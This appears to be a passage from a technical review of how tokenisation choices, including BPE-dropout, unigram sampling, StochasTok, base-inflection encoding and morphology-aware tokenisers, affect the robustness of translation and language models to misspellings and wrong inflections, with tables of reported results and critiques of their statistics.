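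Some training methods meant to improve robustness produced the same overconfidence by accident. Raina and colleagues found that most of the apparent gain in robustness disappeared when the attacker first rescaled the model's confidence to a normal range. They recommend doing this in every robustness test.

Using several attacks also helps if researchers combine the results for each input. If two attacks each make a model fail on half of the test sentences, its accuracy is 50% under either one. But if they succeed on different halves, an attacker who can try both will make the model fail on every sentence.

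## Training on randomly varied segmentations

In the small BPE vocabulary built from *low*, *lower*, *newest* and *widest*, the typo *newset* breaks into *new* + *s* + *e* + *t* + *·*. A model trained with this tokeniser always receives *newest* as a single token. It receives *est·* as part of *widest* but never receives *new* as a token, so it has learned little about the pieces of the typo.

Subword regularisation is meant to fix this by training the model on randomly varied segmentations of the same text. The model sometimes receives *newest* whole and sometimes as *new* + *est·*, in the same sentence and with the same correct output. It should learn that the two sequences are equivalent, and it gets practice with the small pieces that typos tend to produce.

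Ordinary BPE gives little of this practice, even for very common strings of letters. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, found that most of the frequent strings they counted nearly always appeared inside a longer token rather than as tokens of their own. This affects the vectors that a translation model learns for its tokens. With ordinary BPE, the nearest neighbours of the piece *withdra* included *aimed*, *molecules* and *publishers*. After training on varied splits, they were *withdrawal*, *withdraw* and similar pieces.

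### Four ways to vary a split

The first method came with the unigram model, which assigns a probability to every possible segmentation. Kudo takes the $l$ most probable segmentations of a sentence $X$ and draws one of them with probability

$$P(\mathbf{x}_i \mid X) = \frac{P(\mathbf{x}_i)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{l} P(\mathbf{x}_j)^{\alpha}}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the draw favours the canonical segmentation. If the model assigns *newest·* 1,000 times the probability of *new* + *est·*, and these are the only two candidates, then with $\alpha = 1$ the split version comes up about once in 1,000 draws. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one of the values Kudo used, the ratio shrinks to $1000^{0.1} \approx 2$, so the split version comes up about a third of the time. Training draws a new segmentation at every update, but the trained system normally uses the canonical one when it translates.

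BPE-dropout produces the same variety with ordinary BPE. At each step of splitting a word, the program discards each available merge with probability $p$, usually 0.1, and applies the highest-ranked merge that is left. It stops when none is left. At $p = 0.1$, *newest* ends up whole with probability 72%, as *new* + *est·* with probability 8% and as *ne* + *w* + *est·* with probability 9%. Setting $p = 0$ gives plain BPE, and $p = 1$ splits every word into characters.

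WordPiece tokenisers take the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, then repeat this on the remainder. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (Hiraoka, 2022) makes the tokeniser skip each matching entry with a set probability. If it skips *newest·*, it takes the next longest match, *new*, and then *est·*.

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tokenises the text normally, then picks a token at random and replaces it with two shorter tokens from the vocabulary that spell the same string. It repeats this for a set number of steps, for example a tenth of the number of tokens. In the small vocabulary, *newest·* can be split only into *new* + *est·*, and a later step could split *new* into *ne* + *w*. The method needs only the vocabulary, so it works with any tokeniser and on existing models. BPE-dropout is harder to add to an existing model because it can produce intermediate pieces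 that the final vocabulary left out.

None of these methods treats all possible splits equally. *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization* (2024) showed that BPE-dropout and MaxMatch-Dropout favour some splits over others. StochasTok cannot produce some splits. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of *re* + *vol* + *ution* in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. All three pieces are in the vocabulary, but neither *revol* nor *volution* is, so StochasTok cannot get from *revolution* to this split by cutting one token in two at a time. Their alternative, Uniform-K, fixes the number of extra cuts in the whole text and chooses with equal probability among all segmentations with that many.

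When Kudo set $\alpha$ to 0, which makes all candidate segmentations equally likely, translation got worse, especially with no limit on the number of candidates. Most of the possible splits of a sentence consist of very short pieces, which look very different from the text that the system later has to translate. Uniform-K avoids this problem by fixing the number of cuts.

### Gains in translation

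Kudo reported gains of one to two BLEU points on clean text for nearly all of his language pairs. Some of this gain came from a weak baseline. For English to Vietnamese, with 133,000 training sentences, his gain over BPE was 2.1 points. When Provilkov and colleagues reran the comparison with a smaller vocabulary, which suits small training sets better, BPE did better and the gain shrank to 0.7 points.

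Kudo also tested his systems on web pages, patents and search queries, which were unlike their training text. His English–German system gained 3.3 points on web pages and 3.9 on queries, compared with 0.5 on the standard test. He uses "robustness" to mean this kind of improvement on unfamiliar text. Web pages and queries probably contain some misspellings, but he did not separate the effect of misspellings from that of unfamiliar vocabulary.

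Provilkov and colleagues tested robustness to misspellings directly by deleting, inserting or replacing a character in one of every ten words. They did not add such errors to any system's training data.

| Direction (training sentences) | Clean, BPE | Clean, BPE-dropout | Misspelled, BPE | Misspelled, BPE-dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (4.5 million) | 27.41 | 28.01 | 24.45 | 26.03 |
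| German to English (4.5 million) | 32.69 | 34.19 | 29.71 | 32.03 |
| English to French (4 million) | 33.38 | 33.85 | 30.30 | 32.13 |
| English to French (16 million) | 34.37 | 34.82 | 31.23 | 32.94 |

BPE-dropout scored higher than BPE on both clean and misspelled text, so it is better whatever the proportion of misspelled text. Misspellings still lowered its score by about 2 points in each row, compared with about 3 for BPE, so between half and three quarters of the loss remained.

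The main drawback is longer training. On 4 million English–French sentences, plain BPE needed 100,000 updates before it stopped improving. BPE-dropout needed 321,000 when it varied the segmentation of only the English and 600,000 when it varied the segmentation of both languages. Translation took only about 3% longer, since the trained system uses canonical segmentation.

On large training sets, it also matters whether segmentation varies in both languages or only in the source. With 16 million sentences, varying both gave 33.66 BLEU on clean text, worse than plain BPE, while varying only the source gave 34.82. A translation system has to handle varied splits in its input, but it gains little from learning to produce the same French sentence in several segmentations.

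### Eight translation directions

Niu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with training sets of 2.9 to 29.3 million sentences. The misspelled test sets again had errors in about one word in ten. The table gives the change in BLEU relative to plain BPE, and the last column for each method gives its break-even noise share.

| Direction | BPE-dropout, clean | BPE-dropout, misspelled | Break-even | Unigram sampling, clean | Unigram sampling, misspelled | Break-even |
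|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −0.05 | +3.75 | 1% | +0.15 | +2.49 | 0% |
| German to English | +0.15 | +2.49 | 0% | +0.24 | +1.78 | 0% |
| English to French | −0.75 | +1.97 | 28% | −0.42 | +0.77 | 35% |
| French to English | −0.02 | +2.09 | 1% | −0.10 | +0.82 | 11% |
| English to Finnish | −0.42 | +2.19 | 16% | +0.20 | +1.53 | 0% |
| Finnish to English | +0.20 | +1.13 | 0% | +0.36 | +0.62 | 0% |
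| English to Japanese | −0.17 | +2.19 | 7% | −1.65 | +0.03 | 98% |
| Japanese to English | −0.59 | +0.69 | 46% | +0.19 | +0.77 | 0% |

On clean text, unigram sampling came first in five translation directions and plain BPE in three, but apart from English to Japanese the gaps are about the size of the sampling error. Niu and colleagues did not find the consistent clean-text gains seen in the smaller experiments, which they attribute to their much larger training sets. Provilkov and colleagues had also seen the gain on clean text shrink as the training set grew.

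Under misspelling, BPE-dropout ranked first by robustness ratio in all eight directions, unigram sampling second and plain BPE last. Averaged over the eight directions, BPE-dropout lost 0.2 points on clean text and gained 2.1 on misspelled text, so it breaks even when misspelled text makes up about 9% of the input. This estimate is steadier than those for single directions.

### No consistent gain on real errors

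Niu and colleagues then tested the same systems on text that people had written online, using Reddit posts from the MTNT collection and French restaurant reviews. They tested the systems before and after further training on 5,800 to 36,100 sentences of the same kind, depending on the test.

| Test text | BPE | BPE-dropout | Unigram sampling | BPE, further trained | BPE-dropout, further trained | Unigram sampling, further trained |
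|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, English to Japanese | 10.75 | 10.76 | 10.52 | 14.88 | 15.26 | 14.68 |
| Reddit, Japanese to English | 9.68 | 9.26 | 9.52 | 10.47 | 11.13 | 11.19 |
| Reddit, English to French | 34.15 | 33.39 | 33.75 | 35.11 | 34.80 | 34.71 |
| Reddit, French to English | 45.84 | 45.84 | 45.94 | 46.49 | 46.88 | 46.89 |
| Reviews, French to English | 30.96 | 31.28 | 31.44 | 34.83 | 34.72 | 34.59 |

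No method beats BPE by more than 0.8 points anywhere, and the sampling error is between 0.5 and 0.95. The steady ranking has disappeared.

Niu and colleagues suggest that their training data already contained the common misspellings, which is plausible because the French data included millions of sentences collected from the web. If *definately* often appears in the training data alongside its translation, a system gains little from learning what the fragments mean. The online texts also contain emojis and grammatical errors, and it is not obvious how training on different splits would help with those.

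A simpler explanation is that the Reddit posts contained too few errors for any gain to show. Peters and Martins put the share of misspelled English words in a Reddit test set at 2.18%, about a fifth of the rate in the synthetic test. For English to French, BPE-dropout lost 0.75 points on clean text, and misspelling 10% of words shifted the comparison 2.72 points in its favour. If that shift is proportional to the error rate, it would be about 0.6 points on Reddit, too small to make up for the loss on clean text. We would therefore expect a small loss on Reddit even if BPE-dropout works as well on real misspellings as on synthetic ones, so we can't determine from this experiment whether it does.

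The size of the training set matters too. Park, Sung and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation*, trained French–English systems on only 232,000 sentences and did find gains on Reddit posts. They compared Kudo's sampling with their own method. For some words in each training sentence, this method uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which split would raise the loss most, and trains on that one. They reasoned that a unigram model rarely samples the odd splits that typos cause.

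| Training, French to English | Clean | 10% of words misspelled | 50% of words misspelled | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical segmentation | 37.9 | 30.7 | 11.4 | 27.6 |
| Unigram sampling | 38.1 | 33.2 | 14.7 | 29.3 |
| Most harmful split | 38.5 | 34.8 | 21.8 | 30.2 |

One of their examples contains two typos, *fenêpres* for *fenêtres* ("windows") and *taile* for *taille* ("size"). The ordinary system translated the phrase as "Small chicks, a dehumanizing carve", and the system with Kudo's sampling translated it as "Small fentress, a dehumanizing tail". The system trained on the most harmful splits correctly translated it as "Small windows, a dehumanizing size".

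On the same Reddit posts, the plain BPE system of Niu and colleagues, trained on 22 million sentences, scored 45.8 BLEU. This is 18 points higher than the ordinary system of Park and colleagues, and differences in how the two groups computed BLEU can explain only a small part of the gap. Varied splits added at most 2.6 points. The method is worth using when training data is limited, but where more data exists, collecting it improves the translation of Reddit posts far more.

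### Language models and re-split text

Much of the recent work on language models instead tests whether a model can handle correctly spelled text that has been cut into unusual pieces. Sims and colleagues, for example, gave two small models the prompt "The chef sighed and put the" in six segmentations. The model trained with StochasTok continued with "dish on the table" for five of the six. The ordinary model did so once, and otherwise produced continuations such as "knife in his mouth".

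Reading re-split text differs from handling a misspelling. The pieces *new* + *est·* still spell *newest*, but *new* + *s* + *e* + *t* + *·* spell *newset*. A model that has learned to put pieces back together will correctly assemble *newset*, and must then work out which word the writer meant. Users never send re-split text, because the tokeniser always gives correctly spelled text its canonical segmentation. Learning to read re-split text therefore helps ordinary users only if the skill carries over to real errors. Sims and colleagues list robustness to spelling mistakes as a possible benefit for future work to investigate.

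Steger and colleagues have made the most thorough study of this kind, and its best-known figure needs the same caution. They trained Llama-1b, a small open model from Meta, on a set of word puzzles such as "Which word has the most letter 'n's?". With canonical segmentation it answered 94.0% correctly. When they cut up the questions at random, accuracy fell by 29.8 points. Adding varied splits to the training on puzzles removed most of that loss:

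| Segmentation in training | Extra cuts per token | Accuracy, canonical questions | Change when re-split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |

Uniform-K is clearly better at the low rate, and the two are equal at the higher one. The protection barely changed accuracy on canonical questions.

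But these puzzles are about letters, where the choice of tokens should matter most. Even a large change of tokens does modest harm when the question is about meaning. On six ordinary question sets, covering school science and everyday reasoning, re-splitting the question lowered the score of a larger Llama model with 8 billion parameters by only 1.9 to 7.4 points.

That larger model was part of an experiment that involved no training. Steger and colleagues put ten solved examples in the prompt and re-split those as well, to see whether the model would adapt. On the puzzles, accuracy on re-split questions rose from 70.3% to 81.8%. On the ordinary question sets it rose by 0.5 to 2.7 points, while accuracy on normal questions changed by −1.2 to +1.4 points. Where normal accuracy fell, re-split questions would have to make up between 21% and 57% of all questions for the gain to offset the loss,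 so there is little reason to use this variant.

### The cost of varied splits in pre-training

The results are less favourable when the variation starts in pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Steger and colleagues pre-trained a model with 50 million parameters twice, once on canonical text and once with StochasTok at a high rate of 0.5 cuts per token. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training with StochasTok raised perplexity on canonical text from 29.8 to 53.1, but lowered it from 474.7 to 30.3 on text re-split at the same rate.

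Accuracy on multiple-choice tests followed the same pattern:

| Test | Canonical training: normal, re-split | Varied training: normal, re-split | Break-even share of re-split text |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 37.8%, 27.2% | 33.0%, 31.2% | 55% |
| Grammatical sentences | 84.8%, 69.0% | 83.0%, 80.4% | 14% |
| Cause and effect | 66.0%, 49.0% | 61.0%, 59.0% | 33% |
| Likely continuation | 31.6%, 27.4% | 29.6%, 30.6% | 38% |

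Since no ordinary text arrives re-split, these thresholds count against the method unless the gains extend to other kinds of noise.

Part of the loss arises because a language model in pre-training predicts the same text that it reads. Varied splits therefore make it spread its predictions over many segmentations of each word, while the multiple-choice tests score only the canonical segmentation of the answer. In later training on questions and answers, one can vary the segmentation of the question and keep the answer canonical, the same remedy that Provilkov and colleagues found for large translation datasets.

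The rate also matters. Sims and colleagues used 0.1 cuts per token and saw no loss on four standard benchmarks. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) reports that BPE-dropout made results on clean text 1.4% worse than those of a model trained on canonical splits alone. Rates are hard to compare between methods, though. With Llama 3's tokeniser, Steger and colleagues found that BPE-dropout at $p = 0.1$ added an average of 0.75 cuts to a 15-word sentence, whereas the same setting made Provilkov and colleagues' sentences about 25% longer.

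### Actual misspellings in a language model

The one part of the study by Steger and colleagues that involves altered text uses TokSuite, the test set of Altıntaş and colleagues. It contains typos, abbreviations, old spellings and other variations that a tokeniser may handle badly. With its normal tokeniser, the small model pre-trained on varied splits scored 36.2% overall, against 37.5% for the one pre-trained on canonical text. The average hides large movements in both directions:

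| Kind of text | Canonical pre-training | Varied pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring-key errors | 29.3% | 41.5% |
| Historical spelling | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Words spelled out letter by letter | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Contractions | 58.5% | 41.5% |
| Abbreviations | 37.8% | 27.0% |
| Web search queries | 35.1% | 24.3% |
| Colloquial variants | 42.5% | 35.0% |

The gains on neighbouring-key errors and old spellings fit the theory, since both kinds of spelling break words into unusual pieces. The losses are on common forms such as contractions and abbreviations, which a model probably learns best as fixed tokens.

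These figures are very uncertain because each category has only about 40 questions. The percentages for neighbouring-key errors correspond to 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41, a gain of five questions. The table also lists the largest changes among many categories, and some changes of this size would appear by chance. It is weak evidence that varied splits help a language model with typos or hurt it on search queries.

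### Splits at grammatical boundaries

Varied segmentation could in principle also help with wrong inflections. Kudo argued that a model can learn how *books* is built if it sometimes receives the word as *book* + *s*. Such a model should handle a learner's *two book* better. Varied segmentation would not help with *I have went*, since no split of *went* contains *go*.

Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026), in *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, compared the splits from BPE-dropout with the grammatical boundaries recorded in a dictionary for English, German, French and Spanish. On average, BPE-dropout matched the boundaries only slightly better than plain BPE, and well-placed splits were rare among its samples. A model that is trained on varied splits only in a short final stage may therefore see very few well-placed ones.

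This may be why it matters when BPE-dropout is applied. Visser and colleagues trained BERT models on small amounts of text and then on specific tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. BPE-dropout usually worked best when they used it in both stages. Using it only in the second stage sometimes gave worse results than never using it, mainly when the task had little training data.

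In the second stage, they also deliberately used the grammatical split for a quarter of the words that had a usable one. This helped models pre-trained on canonical segmentations more than models that had already seen random splits, which suggests that some of the benefit of BPE-dropout comes from the few random splits that happen to fall between a stem and its ending.

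## Encoding the base word and its inflection separately

Varied segmentation cannot connect *went* with *go*, because no split of *went* contains *go*. Tan and colleagues' Base-Inflection Encoding (BITE) makes the connection by replacing each inflected word with its base form and a separate symbol for the inflection before the tokeniser splits the text. *Took*, *taken* and *taking* all become *take* plus a symbol, so choosing the wrong form changes only the symbol.

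### The encoding step by step

BITE works through a sentence as follows:

1. Split the sentence into words and punctuation marks.
2. Label each word with a part-of-speech tagger, a program that infers a word's grammatical role from its context. The labels also mark inflection. VBZ stands for a third-person singular verb in the present tense, VBP for any other present-tense verb, VBD for the past tense and VBN for a past participle.
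3. Find the base form of each noun, verb and adjective, using a dictionary and a set of rules. Write the base form, then the label as a symbol of its own. A word that is already in its base form gets no symbol, and all other words stay as they are.
4. Give the result to an ordinary subword tokeniser, which can still split rare base forms into pieces.

The question that Tan and colleagues altered with MORPHEUS shows the effect. If the tagger reads *suspended* as a participle, the steps give these symbols:

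| Question | Symbols after BITE |
|---|---|
| When is the suspended team scheduled to return? | When, be, **VBZ**, the, suspend, VBN, team, schedule, **VBN**, to, return, ? |
| When are the suspended team schedule to returned? | When, be, **VBP**, the, suspend, VBN, team, schedule, to, return, **VBD**, ? |

Only two of the twelve symbols change, both of them grammar symbols (in bold), and every word stays the same. Without BITE, and with each word as a single token, three of the question's nine tokens change: *is*, *scheduled* and *return*. The model still receives the error, since VBP has replaced VBZ, but the error no longer obscures which verb the writer meant.

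Tan and colleagues found that, over a whole test set, BITE made the clean and altered sequences only 1% to 2.5% more similar. This increase is small compared with the gains in accuracy below. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from preserving the base words rather than from the number of symbols preserved.

The original sentence can usually be rebuilt from the symbols, so a model can also write text in this form. The exceptions are words with two forms for the same role, such as *dreamed* and *dreamt*.

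### Scores under attack

For the tests with BERT, Tan and colleagues assigned the grammar symbols to unused entries in the published model's vocabulary. They then trained it on each task without adding wrongly inflected sentences to the training data. Finally, they ran MORPHEUS from scratch on every model.

One task was question answering on SQuAD 2.0. The other was MultiNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. MultiNLI has two test sets, one with the same kinds of text as the training data and one with different kinds. The translation model was a large English–German Transformer trained from scratch, with BITE applied to the English side.

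| Test | Clean, ordinary | Clean, BITE | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, BITE | Break-even noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, familiar text (accuracy) | 83.44 | 83.01 | 58.70 | 76.11 | 2.4% |
| Inference, unfamiliar text (accuracy) | 83.59 | 83.50 | 59.75 | 76.64 | 0.5% |
| Answerable questions (F1) | 74.58 | 74.50 | 61.37 | 71.33 | 0.8% |
| All questions (F1) | 72.75 | 72.71 | 59.32 | 69.23 | 0.4% |
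| English to German (BLEU) | 29.13 | 29.61 | 14.71 | 17.77 | 0% |

In the four BERT tests, BITE removed between 71% and 76% of the loss that the attack caused. On clean text it lowered scores by at most 0.43 points, which is about the size of the sampling error on a test set of 10,000 examples.

Ordinary learners' errors do less damage, so they would raise the break-even shares. But three of the four losses on clean text are below 0.1 points, and the break-even shares for those three would stay below 5% even if BITE gained only 2 points on real errors.

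BITE improved translation of both clean and attacked text, but it removed only 18% of the loss under attack. The system still lost 40% of its BLEU score, compared with about half without BITE. The gain on clean text, 0.48 points, is as large as the sampling error that Niu and colleagues measured for a single BLEU score, so it may be due to chance. Training with BITE also reached its best point after 20,000 updates instead of 28,000.

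The protection is probably weaker for translation because the output has to render every altered word. If MORPHEUS changes *strikes* to *struck*, BITE gives the model the past-tense symbol, and a faithful German translation no longer matches the reference.

### Against training on altered sentences

The main alternative to BITE in 2020 was adversarial fine-tuning, which adds sentences with altered inflections to the training data and then trains a finished model on it for one more pass. Tan and colleagues added four altered copies of the training set and compared the resulting model with a BITE model that had also received an extra pass, but on the original data only. BITE is the better choice when the share of attacked text exceeds the figure in the last column.

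| Test | Clean, fine-tuned | Clean, BITE | Attacked, fine-tuned | Attacked, BITE | Break-even noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, familiar text | 83.86 | 82.21 | 83.87 | 81.05 | never |
| Inference, unfamiliar text | 83.86 | 83.36 | 75.77 | 81.04 | 9% |
| Answerable questions | 79.07 | 75.46 | 72.21 | 72.56 | 91% |
| All questions | 74.45 | 73.69 | 68.23 | 70.66 | 24% |

BITE did better than fine-tuning under attack in three of the four tests, but fine-tuning did better on clean text in all four. Fine-tuning even beat the ordinary model on clean text, by 4.5 points on answerable questions. Part of that gain came from extra training updates, because the added copies made the training data larger. Fine-tuning also takes more computation than BITE, since it requires running the attack on the training data and then training on several times as much text.

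The fine-tuned model's accuracy under attack was 8 points lower on unfamiliar text than on familiar text, while BITE's was the same on both. Tan and colleagues consider this a practical advantage for BITE, because real users rarely write like the training data. However, one figure behind the comparison looks wrong. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher under attack (83.87) than on clean text (83.86), although MORPHEUS keeps only changes that hurt the model. If the 83.87 is a misprint, or comes from sentences made for an earlier model, the 8-point gap is unreliable too.

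### What the grammar symbol is worth

The grammar symbol carries both useful information and the error. To separate the two effects, Tan and colleagues replaced every grammar symbol with the same dummy symbol, so the input showed that a word was inflected but not how.

| Test | Clean, grammar symbol | Clean, dummy | Attacked, grammar symbol | Attacked, dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, familiar text | 83.01 | 82.28 | 76.11 | 80.17 |
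| Inference, unfamiliar text | 83.50 | 83.18 | 76.64 | 81.21 |
| Answerable questions | 74.50 | 68.85 | 71.33 | 70.68 |
| All questions | 72.71 | 72.90 | 69.23 | 69.29 |
| English to German | 29.61 | 28.14 | 17.77 | 20.91 |

For inference, the dummy raised scores by more than 4 points under attack and lowered them by less than 1 point on clean text. Whether one sentence follows from another seldom depends on a verb's tense. For translation, the dummy raised BLEU by 3.14 points under attack and lowered it by 1.47 points on clean text. It is better for translation only if more than 32% of the text is as damaged as the attacked sentences. For inference, the threshold is 15% on familiar text and 7% on unfamiliar text.

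On answerable questions, the dummy symbol appears to lower the score on clean text by 5.65 points, and Tan and colleagues conclude that question answering needs the grammatical information. But the same model scored higher under attack (70.68) than on clean text (68.85), which is as implausible as it was for the fine-tuned model. On the full set of questions, models using the two kinds of symbol scored almost the same. The evidence for a large loss in question answering is therefore weak, while the loss in translation is much clearer.

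Even the dummy model lost 2 points of accuracy under attack on each inference test. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the tagger, which the altered sentences can mislead. The encoding also retains part of the error, because a word in its base form gets no symbol. In the question about the team, changing *scheduled* to *schedule* removes a dummy symbol, and changing *return* to *returned* adds one.

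### The dialect test

Tan and colleagues also wanted to know whether BITE helps with dialects, but there were few labelled tasks in AAVE or Colloquial Singapore English. They used a substitute, pseudo-perplexity, which measures how well a model guesses hidden words. A program hides 15% of the tokens in a text at random, and BERT assigns a probability to each hidden token given the words on both sides. If $L$ is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities and $N$ the number of words in the text, then

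$$\text{pseudo-perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{L}{0.15\,N}\right).$$

They trained BERT further on Wikipedia and books, with and without BITE, then tested both versions on about 1.1 million words of interviews with AAVE speakers and 46 million words from a Singaporean computer forum. Lower scores are better.

The choice of $N$ matters a great deal. Tan and colleagues counted the grammar symbols as words, which raised $N$ for the forum text from 45.8 to 52.0 million. They argued that the original word count would penalise BITE for its longer sequences. The last column below recalculates the BITE scores from the published totals with the original word count:

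| Text | Ordinary | BITE, as published | BITE, original word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquial Singapore English | 92.6 | 52.7 | 89.9 |
| AAVE | 13.9 | 9.8 | 14.0 |
| Standard English | 7.7 | 7.9 | 10.8 |

The published scores suggest that BITE makes dialect text much easier to predict. With the same $N$ for both models, nearly all of the improvement disappears. The total $L$ changed by less than 1% on either dialect, so the lower scores come from dividing by a larger number. (The paper prints the two totals for Singapore English in the reverse order, but its own perplexities follow only if they are swapped.)

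There may still be a small benefit. On Standard English, BITE raised $L$ by 17%, because the model had to guess the grammar symbols as well as the words. On the dialects it also had to guess the symbols, but $L$ hardly increased. In another version of the test, Tan and colleagues reduced words to their base forms and added no symbols, which leaves $N$ unchanged. The score fell from 92.6 to 85.4 for Singapore English and from 13.9 to 13.3 for AAVE, and rose slightly for Standard English. Part of the fall is expected, because text without inflections leaves less to guess.

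Even with an agreed word count, pseudo-perplexity would be only a proxy for performance on a task. A model that assigns a sentence high probability can still answer a question about it wrongly, and a low probability for *lah* doesn't necessarily prevent the model from interpreting the rest of the sentence correctly. The test therefore doesn't show how much BITE would help a Singlish speaker who asks a question or wants a translation.

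### Tagger errors, misspellings and length

BITE depends on its tagger, which labels 97.2% of words correctly in *Wall Street Journal* articles. But BITE is designed for text with unusual grammar, which is harder to tag. In one test sentence, "it could turns out even better", the tagger labelled *turns* as a singular noun, so BITE left the word whole instead of splitting it into *turn* and an inflection symbol.

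BITE helps with wrong endings and irregular forms but offers little against typing slips, because misspellings cause tagging errors and keep the dictionary from finding the word. If someone types *takne* for *taken*, BITE cannot reliably recover *take*, and the subword tokeniser fragments the typo as usual.

Tests with MORPHEUS also favour BITE, because MORPHEUS takes its alternative forms from the same inflection software that BITE uses to find base forms. BITE can therefore look up almost any form the attack produces. Learners, however, produce forms such as *catched*, which a dictionary of correct forms will not list. BITE's rules may recover *catch*, but these tests do not measure how often they succeed.

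Longer sequences are a smaller problem in English. An extra symbol for each inflected word would lengthen the English text by about 18%. The actual increase was generally below 13%, because a tokeniser trained on BITE's output doesn't need to store *climb* and *climbs* separately, which leaves more room in its vocabulary for other words. A Transformer compares every token with every other, so a 13% longer sequence needs about 28% more comparisons.

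Tan and colleagues tested BITE only on English. In a language with more inflection, the extra symbols could make sequences very long, and the method would need a good tagger for that language.

### Longer sequences in Tamil and Turkish

*Morphology-Aware Reversible Semantic Tokenization and Hierarchical Word Composition for Tamil Language Models* (Murugan, 2026) applies much the same idea to Tamil, where one word can combine a stem with endings for number, case, tense and person. The stem often changes before an ending. As the object of a verb, *maram* ("tree") becomes *marattai* and *kāṭu* ("forest") becomes *kāṭṭai*. Murugan's tokeniser uses hand-built grammatical rules to encode each object form as a base form, a noun symbol and a symbol for the object case, plus a symbol for the changed stem of *maram*.

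Murugan trained small Tamil–English translation systems on 69,591 sentence pairs. The system that used base forms and grammar symbols scored 10.63 BLEU, while the best of three systems with ordinary tokenisers scored 9.92. The first system used an average of 71 input positions per sentence, and the second used 25. Another design condensed each word's grammar symbols into a single position, which cut the average to 29 and scored 10.30. Murugan trained each system only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

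The Tamil system shares BITE's weakness with words it does not recognise. An early version recognised four of the seven words in a line of classical verse and produced 95 tokens, 75 of them single bytes. After Murugan extended the dictionary and rules, it recognised all seven and produced 41 tokens. A misspelled word would probably have the same effect as an unknown one, so one typo could both deprive the model of the base form and lengthen the input. Murugan lists noisy text among the areas that still need work.

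A tokeniser can also follow grammar without rewriting words, by cutting them only where a stem or ending begins. *Morpheus* (Şakar, 2026), which is unrelated to the attack of the same name, trained a neural network to do this for Turkish. The network split 70% of rare words correctly around their roots, compared with 45% for the best ordinary tokeniser. But it produced 30% more tokens than BPE over bytes, and a small language model trained on its output predicted text slightly worse, at 1.451 bits per character against 1.411. Because this kind of tokeniser keeps the original letters, it cannot connect irregular forms as BITE does.

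### Whether the splits need to be correct

The evidence that grammatical splits improve models is mixed even on clean text. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) reviews research on how closely token boundaries match the boundaries of stems and endings, and reports that a closer match does not consistently predict better performance.

Antall and Saha (2026), in *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?*, tested this directly in Tagalog, which marks some verb forms by inserting letters inside the root. *Sulat* means "write", *sumulat* "wrote" and *sinulat* "was written". Their tokeniser encodes *sumulat* as *sulat* plus a marker for the inserted *um*. They compared it with BPE and with a scrambled version that always splits a given word the same way but removes the wrong letters, so that *sumulat* becomes, for instance, *smulat* plus a marker for *u*.

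With tokenisers of medium fineness, the correct version beat BPE by 1.49 points and the scrambled version by 1.54 on chrF++, a score based on matching characters and words. With coarser tokenisers, the gains were 3.40 and 2.74. In both cases, the gap between the two versions was smaller than the variation between training runs. Antall and Saha suggest that the model may benefit from consistent splitting, whether or not it is correct. Their models had only one to two million parameters and scored about 7 to 11 out of 100, so the result may not hold for useful translation systems.

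This result may not hold for wrong inflections either. The correct version gives *sumulat* and *sinulat* the same root, so a learner who confuses them changes only the marker. The scrambled version usually gives them different roots, so the same mistake would change both the root and the marker. Correct analysis could therefore matter for robustness even if it doesn't matter on clean text, but Antall and Saha did not test altered sentences.

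### Stable splits in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati

One recent tokeniser does come with a test on misspelled and wrongly inflected words. Rathore, Gole and colleagues (2026), in *SuTRA*, changed how BPE chooses its merges for Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. Ordinary BPE ranks a pair of symbols $(a, b)$ by its frequency $f$. SuTRA lowers the rank of pairs that often straddle a grammatical boundary:

$$S(a,b) = f(a,b)\left(1 - \frac{\chi(a,b)}{f(a,b)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

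Here $\chi$ is the number of times the merge would cross a boundary, according to a list of about 560,000 segmented words. If a pair occurs 100 times and crosses a boundary in 40 of those cases, its score is 60 with $\gamma = 1$ and 36 with $\gamma = 2$. The exponent $\gamma$ starts high and falls during training, so the early merges build roots and the later ones may attach endings.

Rathore and colleagues altered 10,000 words per language with typos and changed endings, then compared each word's split before and after. They scored each language on the overlap between the two splits, where 1 means no change, and on how often the alteration disturbed the pieces that cover the root. MorphTok, an earlier tokeniser for Indian languages, also uses grammatical boundaries.

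| Tokeniser | Hindi: overlap, root disturbed | Marathi: overlap, root disturbed | Gujarati: overlap, root disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 0.386, 0.228 | 0.305, 0.324 | 0.319, 0.296 |
| MorphTok | 0.801, 0.067 | 0.823, 0.055 | 0.792, 0.051 |
| SuTRA | 0.875, 0.042 | 0.885, 0.038 | 0.788, 0.040 |

MorphTok's stability comes partly from very fine splitting, with 2.6 pieces per grammatical unit in Hindi. SuTRA is at least as stable with 1.4 pieces, close to BPE's 1.3, so fine splitting cannot fully explain the stability.

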